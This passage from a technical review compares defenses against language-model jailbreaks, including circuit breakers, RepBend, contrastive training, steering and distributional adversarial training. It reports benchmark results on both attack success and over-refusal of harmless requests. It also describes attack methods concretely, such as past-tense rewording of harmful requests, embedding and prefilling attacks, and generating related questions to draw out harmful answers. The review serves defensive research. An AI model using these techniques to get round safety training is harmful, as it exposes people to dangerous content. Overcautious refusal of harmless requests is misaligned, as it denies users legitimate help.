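Llama 3's refusal rate on WildChat rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, counting replies that had turned into gibberish as refusals. Zou and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

RR reduces helpfulness much more on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the released models on such requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, using GPT-4 to judge whether the model complied. The original Llama 3 complied with 92.0% of the requests and the RR version with 52.4%. For Mistral, compliance fell from 100% to 82.0%.

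When Yousefpour and colleagues repeated RR training on their own data, Llama 3 complied with 89.2% of these requests. Their data included material from WildJailbreak, so the retrained model had seen similar prompts. RR can therefore keep most of its protection while refusing fewer of these requests, but the developer may need to supply harmless examples that look like attacks. The original training set contained no jailbreak prompts and did not teach Llama 3 to reliably tell such examples from real attacks.

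### What R2D2 shows about training on one attack

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 only against GCG. In this evaluation, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for TAP-Transfer and 59.9% for PAIR. These figures all come from the same model, so differences in training data or starting model cannot explain the gap. R2D2 resists optimized suffixes much better than fluent requests with the same purpose. Yousefpour and colleagues obtained similar figures for this model, with 8.4% for GCG and 47.1% for prefilled answers.

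Training on GCG also gave some protection against other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without R2D2, and found that R2D2 improved resistance to every attack in their evaluation. The R2D2 model also has a lower attack success rate than Mistral with RR in two of the ten conditions, GCG and translation.

The comparison between R2D2 and RR is limited evidence about their training methods because the two also differed in other ways. Zou and colleagues added RR to Mistral 7B Instruct v2, which already followed instructions, while Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B. They also used different harmful examples. Any of these differences, as well as the choice between training outputs and training activations, could have contributed to the gap between R2D2's average of 31.7% and RR's 9.8%, and to R2D2's lower MT-Bench score of 6.00.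 A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model with the same harmful examples.

### A probe trained on the same data

For one comparison in the original evaluation, Zou and colleagues used the same starting model and training texts for RR and for probes, which are classifiers that read the model's activations. When a probe flags any token of a reply as harmful, the system stops the reply and shows a refusal instead. Zou and colleagues set the probes' sensitivity so that the system interrupted about as many harmless WildChat conversations as RR refused.

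They trained a linear probe and one with two small hidden layers, known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The tests covered plain requests, manual jailbreaks, TAP-Transfer, GCG and the embedding attack. The average attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

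The MLP probe achieved 96% of RR's reduction for Mistral and 87% for Llama 3. On Mistral, it also outperformed RR against manual jailbreaks and the embedding attack. Much of the protection may therefore come from having labeled examples and acting on activations throughout the reply. Retraining the model to change those activations added a smaller improvement against these attacks.

The conditions favored the probes, though, because none of the attacks was designed to evade them. GCG and the embedding attack optimized their inputs to make the model comply, with no penalty for triggering the probe. RR changes the model itself, so the same attacks had to overcome its defense to make the model comply.

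### Images, function calls and other failures

Zou and colleagues also tested RR on images and tool calls, formats included in its training data. They attacked a Mistral-based model that accepts images by making small changes to an image until the model gave an affirmative answer. On 133 harmful pairs of images and requests, RR reduced compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests did not help; the model given it complied 96.2% of the time.

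The function-calling test had 100 requests to take harmful actions with software tools, such as sending a fraudulent email. When the attacker forced Llama 3 to begin its reply with the name of a tool, RR reduced compliance from 82% to 14%.

Casper and colleagues ran the earliest comparable tests of LAT, on failures other than jailbreaks. They plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness and measured the area under the curve. On their image classifier, untargeted LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on the images did.

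LAT's gain was far smaller in the test closest to jailbreaks, at only 1.1% over embedding-space adversarial training. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to detect descriptions of people being injured, then tested it on passages that people had written to fool it. The researchers chose which layer to perturb by comparing ordinary and robust performance across layers. A developer with no examples of a future attack would have less information for making that choice.

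### Representation bending

Later researchers kept RR's basic approach and changed the loss. Yousefpour and colleagues call their method representation bending, or RepBend. Like RR, it compares the activations of a frozen original with those of a trained copy. If v_s is the difference between the two on safe text and v_u the difference on unsafe text, the loss is

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A) + γ KL

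The first term keeps activations on safe text where they were, and the second moves those on unsafe text away. A is the set of the copy's activations on unsafe requests, and cos(A) is their average similarity to one another. Raising this similarity encourages the model to respond similarly to all such requests, ideally with a refusal. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on harmless text. The constants α, β and γ weight the last three terms.

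The second term keeps falling without limit as the activations move farther apart, whereas RR's rerouting loss stops falling once they are at a right angle.

Yousefpour and colleagues used eight tests: one set of plain harmful requests, four sets containing ready-made or rewritten jailbreaks, and three attacks that need access to the model. They compared RepBend with the released RR models and with RR models they had trained themselves on the RepBend data. All figures are percentages:

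| Model | Measure | Original | RR, released | RR, retrained | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Average attack success | 60.6 | 11.7 | 19.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral | Compliance with harmless jailbreak-like requests | 100 | 82.0 | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3 | Average attack success | 34.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 | Compliance with harmless jailbreak-like requests | 92.0 | 52.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

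For Llama 3, most of RepBend's advantage over retrained RR comes from the embedding attack, which succeeded 3.3% of the time against RepBend and 41.7% against retrained RR. Across the other seven tests, attacks succeeded about 3.1% of the time on average against RepBend and 3.8% against retrained RR. The gap on those seven tests is much larger for Mistral, where the averages are roughly 3.4% for RepBend and 14% for retrained RR. RepBend's advantage against attacks that do not alter embeddings therefore depends heavily on the model.

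The attacks in this comparison are also less clearly unseen than those in the original evaluation. RepBend's training data included jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix datasets. Yousefpour and colleagues class seven of the eight tests as outside the training distribution, but some of those tests contain role-play and persuasion prompts that may resemble the training prompts. GCG, prefilled answers and the embedding attack are clearer cases of unseen attack families. RepBend and the released RR version of Llama 3 performed nearly equally against GCG and prefilled answers. Prefilled answers succeeded on about 10 of 240 requests with RepBend and 8 with RR.

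The same study includes negative preference optimization (NPO), an output-level method that makes harmful replies less likely. On Llama 3, attacks that needed no access to the model's internals succeeded 1.1% of the time against NPO and 3.0% against RepBend. The three attacks that needed this access succeeded 26.5% of the time against NPO and 3.3% against RepBend. A low attack success rate on fixed prompts is therefore possible without training activations, but the NPO model over-refused, complying with only 43.2% of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

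### Contrastive representation learning

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, also train the model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart. Contrastive learning places similar examples close together and different ones far apart. For harmful text, let h be the original activation, h′ the new one and c the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. With a distance d and a margin m, the loss is

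L = ReLU(d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

Simko and colleagues set m to 1,500 for harmful text. If h′ is 400 from the average and 1,200 from its original position, the loss is 400 − 1,200 + 1,500 = 700. The loss is zero when h′ is at least 1,500 farther from its original position than from the average. A second loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from c. Simko and colleagues call the combination a triplet loss because each comparison involves three points.

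During training, another version adds a small module that disturbs the activations at a randomly chosen layer to bring out harmful answers. This method uses the main idea of LAT and supplies examples that are harder for the defense to separate from harmless text.

The tests on Llama 3 used GCG, an embedding attack and REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that searches for prompts whose replies a judge rates as harmful. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate according to HarmBench's judge and the second is the rate according to StrongREJECT:

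| Defense | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 / 18.8 | 52.5 / 40.0 | 100 / 90.2 |
| RR | 2.9 / 1.4 | 13.8 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 / 0.0 | 11.3 / 6.3 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with added module | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 2.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

The triplet models have the lowest attack success rates, but the samples are small. The two GCG attacks used 80 requests and the embedding attack used 41, and only the best of six attempts at each request counted. Zero successes on 80 requests is consistent with a true rate of almost 4%. RR's rate against ordinary GCG was already below 3%, so these results don't establish that the triplet loss is better than RR against that attack.

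The measured success rate also depends on the judge. The embedding attack on RR succeeded 90.2% of the time by HarmBench's standard and 29.3% by StrongREJECT's. Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to replies that start by complying and then turn into nonsense, which HarmBench's judge tends to count as successes. Circuit breakers are meant to produce such replies, so the choice of judge affects their scores more than those of a model that simply refuses.

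The released RR model and the triplet models were trained on different data, which could explain some of the difference in their results. To test the effect of the loss, Simko and colleagues trained a reduced version of the triplet method, similar to RR, on the same data as the full method. By StrongREJECT's standard, the embedding attack succeeded against this version on nine of the 41 requests. The full triplet loss reduced this to five, and adding the attack module reduced it to two. The differences are only a few requests, but they suggest that the gain does not come from the data alone.

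With Mistral, the triplet model did worse than RR against the embedding attack by HarmBench's standard (the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, versus 85.4% for RR) but better by StrongREJECT's (34.2% versus 41.5%).

Simko and colleagues also measured how much each defense changes activations when a harmful example is in another language or has random capital letters. For each example, they divided the size of this change by the size of the change for the original text and kept the smallest ratio. A ratio near 1 means the defense changes the altered text as much as the original, and a ratio near 0 means it barely changes the altered text. By ordinary distance, the average was 0.63 for RR, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet loss. The effect of training on one form of harmful text therefore carries over considerably to others, though less under RR. The measure does not show whether the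 remaining difference is enough for an attack to succeed.

These methods can also damage ordinary abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend version of Llama 3 answered 49.1% correctly, compared with 75.4% for the original. On one problem, it began the calculation and then wrote gibberish. The triplet model scored 74.3% and RR 75.4%. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that RepBend lowered the average score on eight benchmarks only slightly, from 67.1 to 65.9. In Simko and colleagues' tests, RepBend had almost no effect on Mistral's GSM8K score, so the damage may depend on the model.

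### Attacks adapted to the defense

All these evaluations run known attack algorithms, mostly with standard settings. They can show that a defense resists attacks left out of its training, but an attacker could study the defense and adapt the attack to it.

GCG optimizes a prompt only to get an affirmative opening. If a circuit-breaker model gives one and then turns to nonsense, the attack has met its objective but the attacker has gained nothing. REINFORCE-GCG scores whole replies instead, and in tests by Simko and colleagues it raised RR's attack success rate from 2.9% to 13.8% as measured by HarmBench. Many of the extra successes may be of little use to an attacker, since the StrongREJECT rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.8%. The original evaluation by Zou and colleagues also used a fairly simple prefilling attack with generic openings, and they noted that text written for the particular request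 can work better.

An attack's settings can change which defense appears stronger. As scored by StrongREJECT, one configuration of Simko and colleagues' embedding attack succeeded 12% of the time against RR and 2% against RepBend, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RR and 20% against RepBend.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of embedding attacks on the released RR models from 9.6% for Llama 3 and 15.7% for Mistral to 100% for both. The original embedding figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of worst-case robustness. Schwinn and Geisler caution that embedding attacks are an unrealistic threat to closed models, but the attacks remain relevant to open-weight models because anyone with a copy of the model can supply whatever vectors they like.

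Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's validation set to help choose RR's settings, so the settings may suit those attacks better than others. Simko and colleagues ran their GCG tests on requests from the same set, which may have slightly helped RR in their comparison. HarmBench has become a common framework for developing both attacks and defenses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this as an advantage because researchers can develop both under controlled conditions. But repeated use of one benchmark also makes it easier to develop methods that suit its particular requests and judge.

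These jailbreak tests used small models. RR's results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model Yousefpour and colleagues tried with RepBend was Qwen 2.5 14B. On that model, RepBend lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 17.2% to 7.5%, and that of a mix of plain requests and jailbreaks from 33.1% to 6.7%. Compliance with harmless jailbreak-like requests stayed at almost 100%. On the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, that compliance fell from 98.8% to 82.8%. Two models from different families are too few to establish a trend with size, and Yousefpour and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether their findings hold for much larger models.

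## Experiments that change what the training data covers

The circuit breaker training set behind these benchmark results covers a wide range of harms. The scores can't show how much of the protection depends on that range, but researchers can test this by retraining a defense on narrower data.

### One category of harm at a time

Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on each, and tested every copy on all six. They averaged each result over six attacks: plain requests, manual jailbreaks, TAP-Transfer, transferred GCG suffixes, prefilled answers and the attack on internal activations. No copy was trained on any of these attacks, so the copies differed only in the harms they were trained on.

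Each copy resisted the attacks well when the requests came from the category it was trained on. On other categories, its robustness depended largely on how close they were to that category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

The results within each category support the main claim for circuit breakers, since training on examples of one kind of harm protected Llama 3 against several attack families that it had never trained on. The results across categories limit that claim, because protection can still depend on the subject even when it doesn't depend on the attack. If a developer overlooks a kind of harm, the model is protected only to the extent that harmful answers on that subject resemble answers in the training set.

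This gives a developer who can label only a few examples a reason to spread them across many harms. But a broad category may transfer better simply because it overlaps with more test categories, and the experiment does not show how many examples each category needs.

The dependence on category also varies between models. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral and found the model relatively robust to changes in the category of harm. They do not explain why the two models differ.

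### Adding attack families one at a time

Other researchers have varied the attacks in the training data instead of the harms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, did this with AlphaSteer, a supervised steering method. Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the system adds a fixed vector r to each activation h:

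h̃ = h + λr

Here r is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refuses, minus the average on harmless prompts, and λ sets how much of r is added. Adding r makes a refusal more likely on any input, including harmless ones. AlphaSteer instead learns an adjustment that depends on the activation, with a constraint meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. Learning this adjustment requires examples of jailbreaks.

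Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B four times, starting with GCG alone and adding more attack families each time. Among these, GPTFuzz mutates jailbreak templates that people wrote, and in the few-shot attack a language model writes new test prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones. The figures are StrongREJECT scores in percent, which measure how harmful the replies were on average, not how often attacks succeeded:

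| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot | Average over unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 | 59.72 |
| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 | 32.29 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 | 29.23 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 | 29.58 |
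| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 | – |

Adding a jailbreak family to the training data nearly eliminated harmful replies to that family but had little effect on the others. AutoDAN's score fell from 35.78% to 1.89% when it was added, while PAIR's fell by only about one point. The average score over unseen families stayed near 30% across the first three rounds of training. PAIR's score dropped from 35.66% to 7.77% only when all six families were in the training data.

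Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised steering mostly memorizes corrections for the jailbreaks it has seen, but the top row of the table makes that look too strong. Training on GCG alone lowered the average score on the other five families from 59% to 32%, so nearly half of the protection carried over. The additional benefit of training on a second and third family did not.

The last round added PAIR, TAP and few-shot attacks together, so the experiment cannot show whether training on PAIR or TAP alone would have protected against the other. It might have, because both use a language model to revise the request.

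These results come from steering a model during use, so they do not directly test circuit breakers or LAT, which change the model's weights. AlphaSteer is also trained on the activations that jailbreak prompts produce, while RR is trained on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues tested RR on the same model and attacks. Its average score was 5.42% with no jailbreaks in its training data, and AlphaSteer's was 5.86% after training on all six attack families. On these attacks, labeling harmful answers worked about as well as collecting examples of every attack family in the test.

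### Simulating jailbroken activations

Chen and colleagues propose a steering method that needs no example attacks. It starts from harmful requests that the model refuses and looks for changes to the activations that would make the model comply.

The search adds a direction v to the activations at an early layer and measures the effect at a later layer t:

Δh_t(v) = h_t(v) − h_t(0)

The search favors directions that produce a large and consistent effect across prompts and penalizes directions that resemble one another. Nothing in it refers to jailbreaks or harmful answers. Yet when Chen and colleagues looked for 128 directions in Mistral, an average of 94 produced a successful simulated jailbreak on a given prompt. The average was 62 for Llama 3 and 75 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

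A small neural network f then learns to correct these activations. It assigns each activation a number, and training makes this number high for refusals and lower for everything else. During use, the system moves an activation uphill in several small steps:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and η is the step size. Training keeps f nearly flat around harmless activations, so they hardly move, and makes it steep around simulated jailbreaks, so they move quickly toward refusal.

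As in LAT, training alternates between an attack and a defense. The inner step searches for directions that f corrects poorly, and the outer step improves f on the resulting activations. The main differences from LAT are that the model's own weights stay fixed and the search doesn't target a particular harmful reply.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with RR, LAT and AlphaSteer trained on all six families. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores over the six families. It also shows over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests close to the boundary with harmful ones. All figures are percentages:

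| Model | Measure | Original | RR | LAT | AlphaSteer | Simulated activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful replies | 14.93 | 3.85 | 5.05 | 5.38 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Over-refusal | 7.4 | 49.0 | 38.4 | 24.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmful replies | 59.72 | 5.42 | 6.70 | 5.86 | 5.26 |
| Mistral 7B | Over-refusal | 1.7 | 83.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful replies | 33.27 | 5.70 | 5.82 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
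| Qwen 2.5 7B | Over-refusal | 4.6 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 25.5 | 23.3 |

All four defenses reach similar levels of safety. The new method is not clearly safer than RR, but it over-refuses less. RR made Mistral refuse 83.3% of the boundary requests, compared with only 3.4% of ordinary WildChat requests in the original evaluation. The comparison favors the new method, however, because Chen and colleagues included 500 OR-Bench requests in its training data.

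They also attacked the defended Mistral model with versions of GCG that took the steering into account. The score rose from 7.10% to 12.55%, and to 15.54% when the attacker also searched for suffixes that f would correct poorly. Both are far below the 63.34% for the undefended model, but the method protects less against GCG when the attacker knows about it.

To explain the results, Chen and colleagues measured how much the simulated activations overlap with real ones. For each attack family, they found the ten directions along which real jailbreak activations vary most, then calculated the share of each simulated activation's squared length that lies along those directions. If a simulated activation were (3, 4) and real jailbreak activations varied only along the first axis, the share would be 9/25, or 0.36. They averaged this share over the 20 simulated activations that matched each family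 best.

As the overlap grew for all six families during training, the score for harmful replies fell. In a version that searched only for a fixed affirmative opening, the overlap grew for just a few families and soon leveled off, and the defense was weaker.

That second result suggests that a narrow target could leave some attack families uncovered, which matters for targeted LAT because it also searches for particular replies. Yet Sheshadri and colleagues found that targeted LAT protected better than untargeted LAT against prefilled answers and GCG, so the best search may depend on the rest of the method. Chen and colleagues present the overlap as an aid to interpretation, not as proof of cause. Both quantities change during training, and a measure based on the 20 best matches does not describe the other simulated activations.

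### Harmful requests in ordinary language

The attack families in these tests are mostly elaborate prompts. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that gaps in coverage can also involve very simple changes. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. For example, a request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail became a question about how people used to make one.

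GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. With up to 20 rewordings of each request, the attack success rate was 88% according to a GPT-4 judge and 65% according to a Llama 3 70B judge. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single rewording succeeded for 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 23% to 98% for R2D2, which was trained against GCG. It reached 27% for Llama 3 8B with a system prompt that encourages refusal.

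The future tense was less effective, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign, or that training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past. The past-tense attack worked best on subjects such as hacking and fraud and less well on harassment and sexual content, where individual words are more likely to reveal that a request is harmful.

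To see whether more data would close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the result on 50 other requests and varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the training data. They also measured over-refusal, using harmless requests on similar topics:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
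|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples of refusals were enough to stop the attack, and the protection extended to requests that were not in the training data. How often the model refused harmless requests depended on how much ordinary conversation was mixed in with those examples. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests. Reducing the share to 2% lowered that rate to 6%, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked.

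This output-level training generalized differently from RR. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse one form of request and also refused it on new subjects, whereas the category-specific RR models learned to block one subject and also blocked it under new forms of attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that RR might stop past-tense attacks without such examples, because rejecting harmful outputs seems easier than anticipating every input that could produce them. They did not test this. They explain the gap by saying that a model represents a sentence similarly across languages but needs distinct representations for different tenses. If so, a defense that acts on activations could also miss these attacks when the answer is in the past tense.

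The most recent models in the study are o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview when GPT-4 was the judge, and on 50% for both when Llama 3 70B was. The replies tended to contain less specific information, however. Both models date from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

Past-tense questions are one example of a broader weakness. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) had a model without safety training generate up to 100 answers to a harmful question. They kept the harmful answers and asked GPT-4o for ten questions that would lead to each one, without ever asking for a jailbreak. The resulting questions had an attack success rate of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5.

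The procedure can produce hundreds of questions from one request, so the target model has many chances to fail. Addepalli and colleagues think the questions work partly because they contain details from the answers, which make a harmful reply more likely. They also found that GPT-4o would write the questions, even though its safety training should make it refuse to answer many of them.

### Two sources of error in adversarial training

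Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer a general explanation for these failures. Let ℓ(x, y) be the highest loss that a disturbance within the permitted limit can cause on a prompt x paired with a harmful reply y. Ideally, training would minimize the average of this loss over all such pairs in natural language:

R_pop = E[ℓ(x, y)]

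They call this average the population robust risk. Since nobody can train on every pair, developers minimize the average over a fixed set of examples. The result can fall short of the ideal because the search around each example is too weak to find the worst disturbance, or because the examples leave out part of the distribution. A past-tense question may be so far from every training example that no disturbance within the limit corresponds to it, however thorough the search.

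Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods improved the search and neglected the examples. Their remedy is to have another model generate the prompts. If R_diff is the average loss on prompts from that model, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. ε is the total variation distance between the generated prompts and natural ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. If 12% of the natural prompts for some harmful reply were in the past tense but 2% of the generated ones were, the distance for that reply would be at least 0.10. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks can differ by at most 0.2, so a measured risk of 0.05 on generated prompts would mean a true risk of at most 0.25.

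For any one harmful reply, replacing one distribution of prompts with the other changes the average of a quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the total variation distance between the distributions. Averaging over all harmful replies proves the bound.

Its assumptions are harder to meet in practice. The loss must have a limit, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. A developer could impose one by cutting off extreme values, but Hu and colleagues removed the cutoffs from their training loss because the model became more robust without them. They also do not measure ε, which would require knowing the true distribution of harmful prompts.

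The bound also assumes that the harmful replies come from the true distribution, while actual training uses a fixed list. It therefore covers prompts missing from the training data for known harms, but not harms missing from the data altogether, which were the weakness in RR's category experiment.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues based distributional adversarial training (DAT) on this argument. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position instead of only continuing from the left. The model can therefore take the opening of a harmful reply and write prompts that might have come before it. Addepalli and colleagues did something similar with two ordinary language models.

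For each of 100 harmful behaviors from HarmBench's training set, the diffusion model wrote 1,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues tried them on the target model and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful replies, or 1,600 in all. This selection also departs from the theory, because the training prompts no longer follow the generator's distribution. Hu and colleagues then ran continuous adversarial training (CAT), the embedding-space method of Xhonneux and colleagues, on these prompts. They restricted only the number of search steps and set no practical limit on the size of the disturbances.

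They compared DAT with earlier defenses on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using five attacks. GCG and PAIR are familiar. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters, and repeated sampling sends the plain request 1,000 times. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. A request counts as broken if any attempt produces a reply with a StrongREJECT score above 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

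| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| RR | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

RR, which blocks harmful representations, and LAT, which trains the model against disturbances, gave little protection against inpainting, an attack absent from their training. The attack succeeded on 92% of requests with RR and 94% with LAT, compared with 98% for the undefended model. The experiment recorded only the models' replies, so it can't show whether the prompts avoided the activations that RR had changed or whether those activations remained usable.

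RR also failed on 56% of requests under Best-of-N, while LAT and CAT failed on none. Training against many small disturbances seems to give protection against random noise in the prompt that RR doesn't. The rule for counting success makes RR's result look worse than a single attempt would, because rare successes and judging errors add up over 1,000 attempts per request. But LAT and CAT had no failures under the same rule and the same judge, so these factors cannot account for the whole difference.

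The model trained on generated prompts alone, without disturbances, resisted inpainting but failed on 88% of requests under Best-of-N. CAT failed on 0% under Best-of-N and 88% under inpainting. These results support the idea of two separate errors. DAT combines the two approaches and does fairly well against both attacks.

A diffusion model wrote both DAT's training prompts and the inpainting attack's prompts, so DAT's result on inpainting does not test it on an unseen attack family. On the other four attacks, DAT does no better overall than MixAT, whose rates are slightly lower on three of them. DAT's large advantage in the last column therefore comes from the one attack that resembles its training data. The pattern is much the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, where DAT reduced the rate for any attack to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

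Hu and colleagues use past-tense rewording and translation as motivating examples but evaluate neither. Either would have been a better test of whether generated prompts cover natural language in general.

DAT also made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests. Its compliance score on XSTest fell from 0.660 to 0.464, about the same as with CAT and LAT. RR scored 0.672, but XSTest was in its training data.

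Hu and colleagues also varied the number of different generated prompts for each harmful behavior. Raising it from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%, compared with 32% in the main results for the same number of prompts. The models in this experiment also scored lower on XSTest, at around 0.4, so they may have been more cautious in general.

The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behavior left a success rate of 61%, higher than the 54% after training on a single effective one. Hu and colleagues conclude that examples help only if they come from the part of the distribution where harmful replies are likely. This suggests that a developer with few labels would benefit from finding out which prompts work on the model before training on them.

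### One example of each attack

All these defenses are meant to be ready before a new attack appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) instead propose adapting after seeing the first few examples of an attack, partly because attackers had publicly broken even strong defenses, including RR, within hours of their release.

Peng and colleagues' benchmark has six attack strategies: PAIR, many-shot prompts, harmful requests inside a coding or table-completion task, requests in cipher, instructions to add a warning instead of refusing, and Crescendo, which approaches the harmful request over several turns. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each. In a step they call proliferation, a language model then writes 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests.

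They compared five ways of using the imitations, including automatically written text filters and an extra instruction added to the user's prompt. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it, was the most effective. The main models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and their weights did not change. The results therefore show how well a guard model learns from a few examples, but they don't show whether training a model's own activations generalizes.

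Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies, and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate about the same as before, and refusals of harmless WildChat requests rose only slightly.

The unseen variants are modified versions of strategies covered by the guard's examples. For ciphers, the examples used the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and the variant used Morse code. For many-shot attacks, the variant only made the prompt longer. The 93.6% therefore measures generalization within an attack family, and the benchmark does not test the guard on families absent from its examples.

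Much of the effect came from the imitations. When the guard trained only on the original examples, repeated to make a dataset of the same size, average attack success across familiar and unseen variants was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. The remaining success rate was roughly 40% lower when the most capable model wrote the imitations than when the least capable did, though it did not fall steadily with capability. One human-supplied example can therefore greatly reduce attack success, but only if a generator can turn it into hundreds of varied prompts.

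The approach also assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, even if checking every reply before sending it would be too slow. At least one attack has to succeed before the guard can learn from it, so Peng and colleagues consider rapid response best suited to cases where a single failure does little damage, and possibly inadequate where one could cause serious harm.

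## Output-level and internal training compared on the same data

The benchmark comparison between RR and R2D2 can't show how much training on activations helps, because the two defenses started from different models and learned from different harmful examples. A matched comparison trains the same starting model several times on the same examples and changes only the loss or the disturbance applied during training, so the examples can't explain any difference in the results.

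*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) uses this kind of control. Its method removes a feature linked to refusal from the model's activations while the model learns to refuse. The baseline trains on the same refusals without removing the feature.

Even with matched data, one method may use far more computation or have more carefully tuned settings. The internal methods also differ in where they apply the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb a model's activations but still compute the loss on its replies. Irpan and colleagues compute a loss on the activations themselves, as do Gautam, Shah and colleagues in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026).

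### Refusal training with and without disturbances

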